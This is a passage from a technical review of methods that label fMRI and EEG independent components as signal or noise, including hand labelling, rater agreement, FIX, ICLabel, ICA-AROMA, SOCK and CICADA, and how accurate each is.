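How well the rule works depends on the rest of the analysis. In the course slides *Data-driven Structured Noise Removal (FIX)*, Griffanti (2014) points out that studies of the resting brain have no prior hypothesis about the signal, so any correlation with noise can produce a false positive. Each noise component kept therefore does more harm in a study that measures ordinary correlations between regions than in one that uses partial correlations.

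Some researchers choose the opposite bias. For *PIRACY*, a procedure for analysing rat brain scans, raters labelled 49 training datasets "aggressively", removing more of the doubtful components. The aim was to leave room to adjust the trained classifier's strictness by changing its threshold.

Hand labels depend on a study's purpose as well as on what its raters see, and a different purpose can even reverse a label. *A novel approach for assessing hypoperfusion in stroke* uses ICA to find brain areas with a poor blood supply. A component that reflects altered blood flow is signal in that study, but a study of neural activity might discard it.

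### Unknown components and unclassified noise

Raters remove components labelled "unclassified noise" because only the cause of the noise is in doubt. They keep components labelled "unknown" because they can't tell whether these are signal or noise, or see evidence of both.

Griffanti and colleagues illustrate unclassified noise with a component that has a slow spectrum, a scattered map and several jumps. They viewed the map at thresholds of 1, 2.3 and 4 and found no grey-matter cluster that was likely to be neural at any of them.

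Many unknown components are mixtures. In some, the rater can identify both parts, such as the default mode network and a large vein. In others, neither part is clear. One of the guide's examples lies mostly in grey matter but matches no known network, and its spectrum has both low and high peaks. The guide recommends keeping mixtures, especially when the signal-like part is in a region important to the study or hard to image, such as the brainstem. Keeping a mixture also leaves its noise in the data. If a scan produces many such components, the researcher can add other cleaning steps or run ICA twice.

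The number of components labelled "unknown" also depends partly on who labels them. Raters use the label when they can't agree, and inexperienced raters can use it to avoid guessing. In the newborn project, the rater often labelled a probable sagittal sinus as unknown for lack of confidence.

### How many components are noise

Griffanti and colleagues tell raters to expect more than 70% of components to be noise. The averages in individual datasets range from about 70% to just over 90%:

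| Scans | Share of components judged to be noise | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults, standard sequence, 3-tesla scanner | 69% | Rummel and colleagues |
| Another standard sequence, 3-tesla scanner | 88% | Griffanti and colleagues |
| Two accelerated sequences, 3-tesla scanners | 88% and 90% | Griffanti and colleagues |
| Standard sequence, 1.5-tesla scanner | 82% | Griffanti and colleagues |
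| Newborns, accelerated sequence | 92% | *The developing Human Connectome Project (dHCP) automated resting-state functional processing framework* |

Individual scans vary much more than these averages do. Among 29 healthy adults, Rummel and colleagues found between 3 and 30 components per person that might be brain networks. A classifier labelled the newborns' components, and the share it marked as noise ranged from 53% to 100%. Babies who moved more had more noise components (a correlation of 0.64). In 19 babies, the classifier marked every component as noise. The researchers kept these scans, reasoning that neural signal might remain in data the components did not cover.

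The percentage of components that are noise can differ from the percentage of signal variance that comes from noise. *Development of a 24-channel 3T phased-array coil for fMRI in awake monkeys* measured variance instead of counting components. Neural signal accounted for 7% of the variance, while structured noise, motion and slow drift together accounted for 30%. Another 60% was unstructured noise, which belongs to no component. The study covered only three monkeys, so the percentages may not hold for other scans.

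### Training raters and measuring agreement

Raters can check their consistency by labelling the same components again after a delay, without seeing their earlier answers. Studies often use two or three raters, who label separately and then discuss their disagreements. If they still can't agree, they mark the component as unknown or ask another expert to decide. Griffanti and colleagues also suggest a second pass with the original labels visible, because the rater will have gained experience by the end of the first pass.

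For the Human Connectome Project, researchers compared hand labels with a classifier's output and re-examined the mismatches. This exposed several "transcription" errors, where someone had recorded the wrong label. The method is efficient, but it can't find errors that both the rater and the classifier make.

Kelly and colleagues report 96% agreement between raters. Carone, Licenik and colleagues (2017) report a similar figure in *Impact of automated ICA-based denoising of fMRI data in acute stroke patients* and explain more fully how they obtained it. Two raters practised on components from five patients until they agreed on 95%. They then labelled the final dataset separately, and did so again a month later. They agreed on 94.7% of components the first time and 94.5% the second. One rater gave 95.4% of components the same label both times, and the other 97.2%.

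These figures are less impressive than they look, because most components are noise. The stroke scans had 53.7 components on average, of which the final labels counted only 8.2 as signal. Two people who each marked 15% of components as signal at random would still agree on 74% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

κ = (0.947 − 0.741) / (1 − 0.741) ≈ 0.8

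This is still good agreement, but the disagreements matter more for the signal components, which are rare. The raters differed on nearly three components per scan. If each rater marked about eight components as signal, they agreed on about seven of them, and each rater labelled as noise roughly one in six of the components the other wanted to keep.

Rummel and colleagues had three raters apply seven written criteria separately and then agree on final labels through discussion. On average, each rater's original labels matched the final ones for 98% of components in six people and 96% in another 29. The lowest match for any one person's scan was 82%. These figures are higher than a comparison between two raters would give, because each rater helped decide the final labels. Two raters who each differ from the final labels on 4% of components can differ from each other on up to 8%.

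The newborn project reports the highest agreement, but it used the weakest test. One rater labelled 4,947 components from 35 babies, and two experts double-checked some of the labels from five of the babies. The experts agreed with 98.6% and 100% of the labels they checked. Checking existing labels probably produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

"Unknown" labels can also hide disagreement. If one rater labels a component as signal and the other labels it as unknown, both labels keep it in the data, so the raters count as agreeing in a comparison of kept and removed components.

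### Agreement without a ground truth

Griffanti and colleagues acknowledge that hand labelling has "no absolute ground truth". Two raters who learned the same wrong rule would agree and both be mistaken. The studies above do little to rule this out. Carone and colleagues trained their raters to agree before measuring agreement, and the experts who checked the newborn labels followed the same guide as the original rater. The guide and FMRIB's public set of example labels come from the same Oxford centre. Agreement between raters who had trained separately would be stronger evidence, and EEG researchers' crowdsourced labels are a step in that direction.

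Recordings of the heartbeat and breathing could be used to check a rater's labels. If a rater labels a component as arterial, for example, its time course should follow the recorded pulse. However, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues note that such recordings vary in quality and availability and don't capture scanner artifacts or head movement. The recordings also can't confirm that a component is signal, since a component that matches none of them may be neural or may come from something nobody recorded. Neither Carone and colleagues nor Rummel and colleagues compared their labels with such recordings.

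EEG can test the signal labels more directly. Griffanti and colleagues describe a study that combined EEG with fMRI in eight people with focal epilepsy. An automatic method first set aside the standard kinds of noise, and the researchers then inspected the remaining components for signs of epileptic activity. In seven of the eight people, they found a component that matched the results of an earlier EEG-based analysis. Some components they could not interpret also followed the epileptic discharges. These results are independent evidence that components can reflect neural activity, and they support keeping the unknown ones.

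Researchers can also create a ground truth by adding a known artifact to clean data. For *ICA-S3M*, a method for cleaning EEG recordings, researchers added a two-second artifact to each of 12 clean segments from each of 29 people, so they knew exactly what a perfect cleaning should leave behind. Only one person labelled the components, so the researchers tested that rater's consistency by training a program to predict the labels from 17 measured properties of the components. The known clean signal is the more valuable check, because a rater can be consistently wrong. However, an artificial mixture may be easier to separate than a real one.

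Most of the evidence for hand labels comes from the results of cleaning. When researchers ran a new ICA on cleaned scans from 210 people in the Human Connectome Project, only three of the 137 components were artifacts. This suggests that the cleaning removed most of the noise shared across people, although Griffanti and colleagues also credit the careful alignment of the brains. The result doesn't show how much neural signal the cleaning removed.

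Carone and colleagues tested whether cleaning made brain networks more consistent. They split their 20 stroke patients into two random halves 500 times and compared the average network maps of the halves. Cleaning with a classifier trained on the patients' hand labels made the maps significantly more similar. But a program that removes only motion components and needs no hand labels did too, so we can infer little about the labels from this improvement.

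A second measure did favour the classifier trained on hand labels. This was the ratio of each network's strength inside its expected area to its strength elsewhere. The classifier raised the ratio, while the motion program left it about the same as in uncleaned data. But the expected areas came from a standard set of 20 networks, so the measure favours results that resemble networks researchers already knew. It would not detect the loss of a genuine network outside that set.

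Cleaning can also be tested on differences between groups of people. In the 2014 slides, Griffanti reports that cleaning made it possible to detect a weakening of the default mode network in 20 people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 21 healthy older people. This effect was already known, so detecting it suggests that cleaning preserved at least some relevant signal. *ICA-based artifact removal diminishes scan site differences in multi-center resting-state fMRI* reports that cleaning also made scans from different sites more alike. That result is harder to interpret, because removing neural signal that differed between the people scanned at each site could also make the scans more alike.

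## Classifiers trained on hand labels

Once raters have labelled the components of a few dozen scans, a program can learn to label the rest. For fMRI, one of the most widely used programs is FIX (FMRIB's ICA-based X-noiseifier), which Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues introduced in 2014. FIX calculates 185 measures from each component and learns from hand labels which combinations of values indicate signal or noise. It treats components labelled "unknown" as signal.

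### What FIX measures

Most of the measures turn a sign that raters look for into a number. If a is a component's time course and m is its map, four of them are:

- jump size = max|da/dt| / std(a)
- frequency ratio = power above f / power below f, with f set to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 or 0.25 Hz
- edge overlap = Σ(m × S) / Σm
- sign balance = [mean(m) / std(m)] / [mean(|m|) / std(|m|)]

Jump size is the largest change between consecutive images divided by the standard deviation of the time course. With an image every 2 seconds, a smooth wave that repeats every 40 seconds has a jump size of about 0.44. A time course that is flat except for one step halfway through has a jump size of 2. FIX calculates five versions of this measure with different denominators.

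In the edge measure, S is 1 for voxels at the edge of the brain and 0 elsewhere, so the result is the share of the map that lies on the edge. FIX also divides the overlap by the size of the edge, which distinguishes a full ring from a small patch on the edge. A third version counts only voxels above a threshold of 2.5. FIX computes all three at five edge thicknesses, because motion affects tissue deeper in the brain in some scans than in others.

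Sign balance is 1 or −1 when all voxels in a map have the same sign, and close to 0 when positive and negative voxels are equally common, as in the striped maps that hardware faults produce.

Other measures use information that ICA does not. FIX correlates each time course with 24 motion series, made from the six realignment parameters, their changes from image to image, and the squares of both. It compares the time course's spectrum with the average of 100 simulated spectra, made by passing random neural activity through a model of the blood response. It also calculates each map's overlap with grey matter, white matter, cerebrospinal fluid and hand-drawn maps of the major veins.

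A few measures, such as voxel size and the time between images, are the same for every component in a scan. They can't separate signal from noise on their own, but they let the classifier adjust the other measures when its training scans come from several protocols.

### Combining 30 classifications

FIX gives the measures to five classifiers. One finds the most similar components in the training data and counts their labels. Another, a decision tree, applies a series of if-then rules. The other three are support vector machines, which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between signal and noise. One uses a flat boundary and two use curved ones.

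Each classifier runs on six sets of measures: all the measures, only those from the time course, only those from the map, and a shortened version of each of these three. This gives 30 probabilities per component, which a final classifier learns to combine. Separate sets are useful because some components look like noise only in their map and others, such as arterial components in the insula, only in their time course.

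To shorten a set, FIX ranks the measures in three ways and keeps any measure that is in the top half of at least one ranking. One of the rankings uses the F-score:

F = [(x̄ₛ − x̄)² + (x̄ₙ − x̄)²] / (sₛ² + sₙ²)

x̄ₛ and x̄ₙ are the measure's averages for signal and noise components, x̄ is its average for all components, and sₛ² and sₙ² are its variances within the two groups. A high score means the two groups' averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

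The F-score undervalues measures that detect rare artifacts. Suppose 90% of components are noise, and a stripe measure equals 1 for the 1% of noise components that have stripes and 0 for everything else. Every component it flags is an artifact, yet its F-score is only about 0.008. A measure whose averages for signal and noise are one standard deviation apart scores about 0.41, 50 times higher, even though the two groups overlap heavily.

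FIX keeps the full sets of measures alongside the shortened ones because discarding low-scoring measures at the start could remove its only means of recognising stripes. The final classifier then sets the weight given to each. The measures overlap. In 53,690 components from 131 people, 36 combinations of measures captured 95% of the variance, but capturing 99.9% took 99 combinations.

Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues compared this arrangement with six ordinary classifiers on eight datasets. FIX had the highest average accuracy when its final classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The best ordinary classifier was a single support vector machine with a curved boundary. Early in development, they had found that FIX's advantage was larger when the training data were poorer.

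### Accuracy on the developers' datasets

To test FIX, the developers trained it on everyone in a dataset except one person, classified that person's components, and repeated this for each person. In the Human Connectome Project, each person had four scans, and the developers left out all four together so that FIX never trained on the brain it was tested on. They report the average share of signal components kept (the true positive rate) and of noise components caught (the true negative rate):

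| Scans | People | Threshold | Signal kept | Noise caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project, 100 scans | 25 | 10 | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Accelerated sequence, clinical scanner | 25 | 20 | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| The same scans plus Human Connectome pilot scans | 39 | 10 | 98.4% | 96.1% |
| Standard sequence, one protocol | 45 | 10 | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Standard sequences, several protocols and scanners | 106 | 20 | 96.1% | 86.0% |

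FIX does best on long, detailed scans from a single protocol. In the mixed dataset, it caught a median of 91.5% of the noise but a mean of 86.0%, so it must have done much worse on some scans than on the typical one.

The developers also ran FIX, without retraining it, on scans recorded months later from 20 more Human Connectome participants. At a threshold of 5, it kept 99.7% of the signal components and caught 99.6% of the noise components. This was a good test of stability over time, although the protocol was the same as for the training scans.

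FIX scores each component for how likely it is to be signal, and removes it as noise if the score is below a threshold. A lower threshold therefore keeps more signal and more noise. On the Human Connectome scans, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Raising it from 1 to 50 reduces the share of signal kept only from 99.9% to 97.4%, and increases the share of noise caught from 96.7% to 99.7%.

In the 45 people scanned with one protocol, FIX caught 95% of all noise components, but roughly a quarter of the components it kept were still noise. Each person had an average of 70.7 components, of which raters had labelled 8.8 as signal. FIX lost about 0.3 signal components per person and kept about three noise components.

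### Agreement with raters

A component counts as correctly classified when FIX's label matches the raters' label, so repeating the raters' consistent mistakes raises FIX's measured accuracy. If the raters label similar components inconsistently, FIX can't learn a rule for those components. Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

FIX agreed with the Human Connectome Project's hand labels on about 99% of components, whereas the two stroke raters in the previous section agreed with each other on about 95%. These figures don't show that FIX is better than a person, because the stroke scans were harder to label. FIX was also trained and tested on labels from the same project, so it could learn how that project's raters tended to label components.

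*CICADA* (Dodd, McHugo and colleagues, 2025) compared FIX with individual raters on the same scans. The scans came from three datasets, two from people with schizophrenia, who moved a lot in the scanner, and one from healthy people who moved little. Two raters labelled 30 scans from each dataset, and a third settled their disagreements. FIX, trained on ten other people from each dataset, matched the final labels for 92.9% of components on average. The two raters' labels matched the final ones for 98.5%, although, as in Rummel and colleagues' study, the raters had helped decide the final labels.

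Most of the difference came from noise that FIX kept. Dodd and colleagues think a larger training set would have helped, since ten people is the recommended minimum. They were also testing FIX against their own program, which needs no training and scored 97.9%.

They warn that overall accuracy can mislead when signal is rare. In the dataset of 45 people, a program that labelled every component as noise would be right 88% of the time. They prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of signal components kept (R) with the share of kept components that really are signal (P):

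F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On data from those 45 people, FIX has a recall of 0.96 and a precision of about 0.74, which gives an F1 of about 0.83. The program that labels everything as noise has an F1 of 0.

### FIX on new scanners and patients

FIX comes with ready-made models that researchers can use without labelling anything. The current documentation, FSL's *FIX*, lists nine, including two for macaques. FMRIB prefers that researchers train their own model, which requires hand-labelled data from at least ten people. The documentation also advises checking the classifications of at least a few scans by eye.

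Carone and colleagues showed how badly a ready-made model can fail. They applied one to their stroke patients, then retrained FIX on the patients' own hand labels, testing each patient with a version that hadn't seen that patient's scans. Each cell below gives the share of signal kept, followed by the share of noise caught:

| Threshold | Human Connectome, own training | Stroke, trained on patients | Stroke, ready-made model |
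|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% / 96.7% | 98.1% / 61.3% | 100% / 0% |
| 10 | 99.6% / 98.9% | 96.3% / 78.5% | 100% / 4.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% / 99.3% | 91.7% / 86.9% | 76.5% / 66.2% |
| 50 | 97.4% / 99.7% | 79.4% / 96.0% | 53.6% / 94.1% |

The ready-made model worked poorly at every threshold. At 10, it removed almost no components. At 20, it discarded about two of each scan's eight signal components and still kept about 15 noise components. Retraining helped a great deal, but the choice of threshold still mattered far more than it did for the Human Connectome scans.

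The ready-made model had trained on healthy volunteers scanned with the same scanner model, voxel size and time between images as the stroke patients, so matching the equipment and these settings was not enough. Stroke changes blood flow, and patients may find it hard to keep still, but scan length may also have contributed. The model's description matches the developers' dataset of 45 people, whose scans lasted ten minutes, while the stroke scans lasted six.

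The rules for hand labelling sometimes have to change as well. *The developing Human Connectome Project (dHCP) automated resting-state functional processing framework* reports that newborns' brains were too small for the scan's resolution to show clearly which tissue a component covered. Besides accepting jumps, the rater therefore relied more on time courses. After training on these labels, FIX kept a median of 100% of signal components and caught 96% of noise. These high figures show that FIX could learn the revised rules, but not that the rules were right.

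Recent studies that trained FIX on their own data have usually fallen short of the Human Connectome results:

- *Implications of Stimulation Modality and Control Condition on BOLD Response* reports 98.1% of signal kept and 89.9% of noise caught, at a threshold of 20.
- *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* reports 91.7% and 89%, after training on 40 people and setting the threshold at 40.
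- *An evaluation of the efficacy of single-echo and multi-echo fMRI denoising strategies* reports that FIX kept 87.7% of signal in one of its two data types, also at a threshold of 40.

A threshold of 40 is twice the upper limit of FSL's suggested range, and in these two studies it removed roughly a tenth of the signal components. Researchers also disagree about how much signal must be kept. The study of stimulation modality cites a minimum of 95%, while the single-echo study cites about 90%.

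Training a separate model for every scanner takes a lot of work. *Age-related changes in brain signal variability in autism spectrum disorder* trained FIX separately for each of nine sites, using 16 to 20 people per site. This meant inspecting components from 160 people before FIX could classify the rest. Half of the 160 were autistic, and they were chosen to vary in age and in how much they had moved, so that each model's training data would cover the full range of scans at its site.

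### ICLabel and its crowd labels

ICLabel takes the opposite approach for EEG, offering everyone a single model trained on recordings from many studies. Its 203,307 components come from recordings held at one centre in San Diego. None had usable labels at first, so the developers built a website with a tutorial and asked EEG researchers to label components. More than 250 people, most of unknown skill, contributed over 34,000 labels for about 8,000 components.

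An algorithm then combined the conflicting votes. For each contributor, it kept a table estimating how often that person gave each of the eight possible answers (the seven categories and a question mark) when a component truly belonged to a given category. It estimated each component's category from the votes, updated the tables to fit those estimates, and repeated both steps 1,000 times. Contributors who agreed with others more often had more influence on the result.

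The tables start from an assumed accuracy of more than 99% for a known expert and 42% for a stranger, with the stranger's remaining 58% spread evenly over the seven other answers. A stranger is therefore five times as likely to vote "brain" for a brain component as for a muscle component, while an expert is about 5,000 times as likely. One expert who votes "brain" therefore outweighs two strangers who vote "muscle". But if a stranger labels 30 brain components and the algorithm accepts every answer, its estimate of that person's accuracy on brain components rises to 95%.

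This method handles careless contributors well, but it can rate contributors as skilled when they share the same error. Many contributors probably learned from the website's tutorial, so their labels are not fully independent. The strong starting assumption about experts limits this problem only where experts have voted.

The algorithm excluded anyone who had submitted fewer than ten labels, and it produced usable labels for 5,937 components. Each label is a mixture, such as 70% eye and 30% muscle, because a component may be ambiguous or combine two sources.

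The developers trained a neural network on these labels. It takes a component's scalp map as a small image, along with the component's power spectrum and autocorrelation, which measures how closely the signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. It returns a probability for each of seven categories: brain, muscle, eye, heart, line noise (from mains electricity), channel noise (from a bad channel) and other.

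They also tried a type of network that could learn from the unlabelled components, but it did worse, so the released classifier was trained on fewer than 6,000 of the dataset's more than 200,000 components.

The single label chosen from the probabilities can depend on how the categories are grouped. Suppose a component is 45% brain, 40% muscle and 15% eye. Brain is the most likely category, but if a researcher merges the other two into "not brain", that label becomes more likely, at 55%. This kind of merging changed the label of five of the 130 components in ICLabel's test set.

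### How accurate ICLabel is

The 130 test components came from ten recordings that were not in the training set, two from each of five studies. Six experts labelled all of them, and the same algorithm combined their answers. *ICLabel* reports balanced accuracy, which is the share of components classified correctly within each category, averaged over the categories. This prevents a common category from dominating the result. The table also shows the better version of IC_MARC, an earlier classifier:

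| Categories | ICLabel | IC_MARC | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (brain or not) | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.597 | not applicable | 0.14 |

ICLabel was slightly worse than IC_MARC at separating brain components from the rest and slightly better at naming the type of artifact. It was more than ten times faster, at about 0.17 seconds per component. Most of its errors came from assigning too many components to "other".

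The experts did not agree closely with one another either. They could choose several categories for a component, and on average two experts shared at least one category for 77% of components but chose exactly the same categories for only 54%. A classifier is unlikely to reach 100% accuracy when the experts who define the right answers disagree this often.

The test was also small and included only one heart component. Balanced accuracy gives every category equal weight, so that component could change the seven-category score by 0.14 if the developers included the heart category in the average, as their formula implies. They draw no conclusions about heart components.

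### EEG from other laboratories

*Convolutional Monge Mapping between EEG Datasets to Support Independent Component Labeling* (Meek, Mendoza-Cardenas and Brockmeier, 2025) examines how a classifier performs on recordings from a different laboratory. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings from 27 people in the United States, using only time-course information, and applied it to 12 people recorded in Europe. On five-minute segments, its F1 score for brain components was 0.93 for people in the American dataset who were not used for training and 0.77 for the people recorded in Europe.

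One difference between the datasets was mains electricity, which produces a spike at 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. Meek and colleagues corrected for such differences by filtering each European recording to give it an American-looking spectrum. At each frequency, the filter multiplies the signal by

H = √(average American power / this person's power)

This shrinks the 50 Hz spike and creates an artificial one at 60 Hz. The F1 score rose to 0.84, recovering a little under half of the loss. With 50-minute segments the improvement was smaller, from 0.83 to 0.86, and not statistically significant.

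ICLabel scored 0.88 on both datasets without adjustment. This suggests that the European labels were not simply harder to match, and that training on varied data handles a change of equipment better than correcting for it afterwards. The paper's introduction reports a score of 0.91 for the adapted classifier, higher than ICLabel's, but in the main results the adapted classifier scores lower than ICLabel at both segment lengths.

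### Children's EEG

A classifier trained on recordings from varied equipment can still do poorly on populations missing from its training set. ICLabel's training set had few recordings from children and none from infants, and a user had already told its developers that it did poorly on infants' brain components.

Arledge, Hollen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Wrong?*, tested ICLabel on 47 children from a trial of a family therapy. By eye, they found 92 components with the regular waveform of a heartbeat, in 27 of the children. ICLabel labelled none of these components as heart, and gave that category a probability below 5% for all of them and 0% for 66. It labelled 13 as mainly brain.

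The researchers then analysed the data with and without the heartbeat components. Among children who had at least one, keeping them raised average theta power (slow brain rhythms) from 0.51 to 0.71 and beta power (faster rhythms) from 0.53 to 0.71. The therapy appeared to affect beta power when the children's eyes were closed, but only in the analysis that kept the heartbeat components.

Misclassification clearly produced a false finding here, but the analysis shows the worst outcome because it kept all 92 heartbeat components, as would happen if a researcher removed only those that ICLabel called "heart". Keeping only the components labelled "brain" would have retained 13 of the 92.

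The study also doesn't establish that the children's age caused the failure. Arledge and colleagues contrast their result with ICLabel's success on adult heartbeats, but the original expert test included only one heart component, too few to show such success. The category proportions in *ICLabel* imply that the training data had only about 90 heart components. ICLabel might also miss many adult heartbeats, and finding out would require running the same test on adults.

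ICLabel's eye and muscle categories may transfer better to children than its brain category. *Minimum data requirements and automated preprocessing for reliable EEG biomarkers*, a study of children with the genetic disorder Rett syndrome, uses ICLabel only to remove eye and muscle components. The stated reason is that blinks and muscle activity look similar at all ages, whereas ICLabel may put children's brain components in "other". With this approach, brain components mislabeled as "other" stay in the data, but so do artifacts that don't come from the eyes or muscles.

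*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends using ICLabel to assist expert inspection rather than replace it, particularly for atypical data. The newer Python version described in *Automatic EEG Independent Component Classification Using ICLabel in Python* (2024) has the same limits, because it uses the same network and gives practically identical results.

### Deep learning for fMRI components

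Some researchers have tried to replace FIX's hand-designed measures with neural networks that learn directly from the data, as ICLabel's network does with scalp maps. One reason is that calculating many measures and running several classifiers takes a long time even after training, as *A deep learning framework for noise component detection* notes.

Anghelescu, Chira and Månsson (2024), in *Automatic Classification of Signal and Noise*, tested two standard image-recognition networks and a network designed for three-dimensional data. They reached up to 98% accuracy on validation scans from the Human Connectome Project and concluded that such networks can replace traditional ICA methods. That conclusion needs harder tests, because FIX already agrees with raters on about 99% of components from that project, and its accuracy there has been a poor guide to its accuracy on patients or other scanners.

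A network without hand-designed measures also has to learn from examples the information that FIX's measures already include, such as the positions of the major veins. A few dozen labelled scans may contain enough examples of common artifacts, but for rare ones, such as certain scanner faults, the network would probably need many more scans than FIX does.

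## Classification by fixed rules and by echo time

FIX works best when someone has already labelled components from the same scanner and the same kind of people, but many studies lack the resources for that. Researchers have two main alternatives. They can set the classification rule in advance, using a few signs that should hold for any scan, or they can change the scan itself so that they can tell from the data whether a change in brightness came from blood oxygen.

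### ICA-AROMA

The best-known program with a fixed rule is ICA-AROMA (ICA-based Automatic Removal of Motion Artifacts), which Pruim, Mennes and colleagues introduced in *ICA-AROMA* (2015). It labels each component as motion or not motion. Where FIX uses 185 measures, AROMA uses four:

- Motion correlation (r) is the strongest correlation, ignoring sign, between the component's time course and any of 72 series derived from the realignment parameters. The program averages the result over 1,000 random subsets of the images, so that a single jump is less likely to decide it.
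- Edge share (e) is the share of the map that lies at or beyond the edge of the brain, not counting the part in fluid.
- Fluid share (c) is the share of the map in cerebrospinal fluid.
- High-frequency content (h) is the frequency that splits the power spectrum into two equal halves. It runs from 0, at 0.01 Hz, to 1, at the highest frequency the scan can record.

The released code labels a component as motion if any one of these conditions holds:

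- c > 0.10
- h > 0.35
- 9.95r + 24.83e > 19.98

The numbers in the third condition come from a linear classifier that AROMA's developers fitted to labelled components, so users don't need training data of their own.

An invented component with r = 0.60, e = 0.55, c = 0.04 and h = 0.20 passes the fluid and frequency conditions. The third sum is 5.97 + 13.66 = 19.63, just under the limit, so AROMA keeps the component. If r were 0.65, the sum would be 20.12 and AROMA would remove the component.

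The third condition depends more on the map than on the time course. AROMA removes a component that correlates perfectly with head motion (r = 1) only if more than 40% of its map is at the edge, and a component with no motion correlation only if more than 80% is. The edge requirement protects the default mode network in volunteers like those of Rummel and colleagues, whose network time courses happened to correlate with their head movements.

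The fluid condition also flags components that have little to do with motion. If 12% of a map lies in the ventricles, AROMA labels the component as motion even when the heartbeat caused it. An arterial component in the insula may lie outside both the fluid and the edge of the brain, so only the frequency condition can flag it. If the scanner takes an image every 3 seconds, the pulse can alias to a low frequency, and then the frequency condition doesn't flag the component either.

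The frequency cut-off also rises with the scanner's speed, because h is relative to the highest recordable frequency. The cut-off is about 0.09 Hz at one image every 2 seconds and about 0.25 Hz at one every 0.72 seconds. A component with half its power above 0.2 Hz would therefore fail in the slower scan and pass in the faster one. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* left AROMA out of its analysis of Human Connectome scans because they use multiband acceleration and AROMA's training data did not use it. Other species also need new numbers. In *A standardized image processing and data quality platform for rodent fMRI*, Desrosiers-Grégoire, Devenyi and colleagues (2024) kept the form of the rule but refitted it for rodents.

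The developers tested AROMA by cross-validation, leaving out several people at a time, and then on resting scans from 100 people and task scans from 118. It removed more motion-related noise than two common alternatives. One subtracts from each voxel's signal whatever it shares with 24 motion series, and the other effectively deletes the images in which the head moved. Cleaning with AROMA also made group-level responses to the tasks easier to detect. A companion paper, *Evaluation of ICA-AROMA and alternative strategies for motion artifact removal*, reports more reproducible connectivity measures in resting scans, without the need to delete images. The task result is the most informative, because the responses should have weakened if AROMA had removed neural signal along with the motion.

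### Rules that adapt to each scan

SOCK (Spatially Organized Component Klassifikator) also needs no training, but it sets most of its cut-offs separately for each scan. Its developers were particularly interested in scans recorded before epileptic seizures, when nobody knows what signal to expect or when. *An automated method for identifying artifact in independent component analysis* describes SOCK's four measures: the smoothness of the map, its overlap with the edge of the brain, its overlap with the ventricles, and the power of the time course above 0.08 Hz.

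For every measure except ventricle overlap, a clustering algorithm compares the scan's components with one another and groups them into high and low, or high, middle and low for smoothness. SOCK then applies a short table of conditions to these groups. The developers wrote the conditions from their experience of labelling scans from five people. Regardless of the other results, SOCK rejects any component with at least half of its active volume at the edge or at least 30% in the ventricles, and these limits are fixed.

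The developers ran SOCK on 2,722 components from 50 healthy people. On average, it marked 55% of each person's components as artifacts (range 26% to 72%). An expert who had not seen the results wanted to keep only seven of the roughly 1,500 rejected components. The developers re-examined those seven and concluded that SOCK had been right to reject them. Four had more than half of their volume at the edge, which the expert had missed. Two others may have contained some neural activity mixed with noise, but cleaner components from the same scan covered the same regions.

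The second look was not blind, and the study doesn't report how many artifacts SOCK missed. Raters usually judge 70–90% of components to be noise, so SOCK, which rejects 55%, probably misses many of them. It is therefore more useful for shortening a rater's list than for replacing the rater.

Unlike AROMA's fixed cut-offs, clustering always produces a high group and a low group, even in a scan where every component is noise. FIX classified every component as noise in 19 of the newborns discussed in the previous sections. SOCK's developers state that it needs at least some components of each kind.

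CICADA, the program that Dodd and colleagues tested against FIX, turns Griffanti and colleagues' guide into rules of this adaptive type. It first ranks the components by

score = S × G² × P

The score is S × G² × P, where S is the smoothness of the map, G its overlap with grey matter, and P the match between the component's spectrum and that of a typical blood response. Each runs from 0 to 1 within the scan. Squaring G lowers the scores of veins beside the ventricles, which are smooth and slow but lie outside grey matter. Suppose such a vein has S = 0.9, G = 0.3 and P = 0.9, and a brain network has S = 0.7, G = 0.8 and P = 0.7. The vein scores 0.07 and the network 0.31. Without the square, the scores would be much closer, at 0.24 and 0.39.

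CICADA then works down the ranking and checks each component for signs of signal and noise. Strong evidence of signal outweighs evidence of noise, in keeping with "innocent until proven guilty". The program stops once it finds five noise-like components or the score falls below the scan's average, and it labels everything further down as noise without checking it. A rater can use the same ranking to review the labels. In Dodd and colleagues' data, this reduced the number of components to inspect by 75% on average.

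### AROMA compared with FIX

In Dodd and colleagues' three datasets, AROMA matched the raters' final labels for 83.8% of components, compared with 92.9% for FIX and 97.9% for CICADA. The comparison puts AROMA at a disadvantage because the raters marked every kind of noise. AROMA is meant to find motion, so each vein or scanner fault it didn't flag counted as an error. The researchers also skipped the blurring that AROMA's users commonly apply first, so that all the programs would work on the same components.

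Besides missing noise, AROMA kept a smaller share of the signal components than CICADA did in the dataset from healthy people who moved little. Those scans used strong multiband acceleration, so the result fits the concern about AROMA's training data, but the study didn't test this explanation.

CICADA's own score also deserves less weight, because its rules come from the guide that the raters followed, and one of the two main raters had helped to develop it. The score shows only that a short set of rules can reproduce the guide's judgements.

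Carone and colleagues compared the programs by their effects on data from stroke patients. The retrained FIX made the patients' networks stand out more clearly from the rest of the brain, but AROMA, which targets only motion, did not. Of roughly 54 components per scan, AROMA removed about 30 and FIX about 42, equal to 25% and 35% of the number of images (120). The components AROMA removed held 71% of the variance, and those FIX removed held 75%. FIX's extra dozen components therefore held little variance, but removing them was probably why the networks stood out more clearly.

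The two programs also reduced fluctuations in different places. AROMA reduced them mostly around the edge of the brain and beside the ventricles, as expected from its rule. FIX reduced them more widely, including around the sagittal sinus, for which AROMA has no condition. Neither program removed all traces of head motion. Carone and colleagues suggest AROMA for studies with many sites and few patients at each, and FIX where the clearer networks are worth the effort of labelling.

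### AROMA's place in current software

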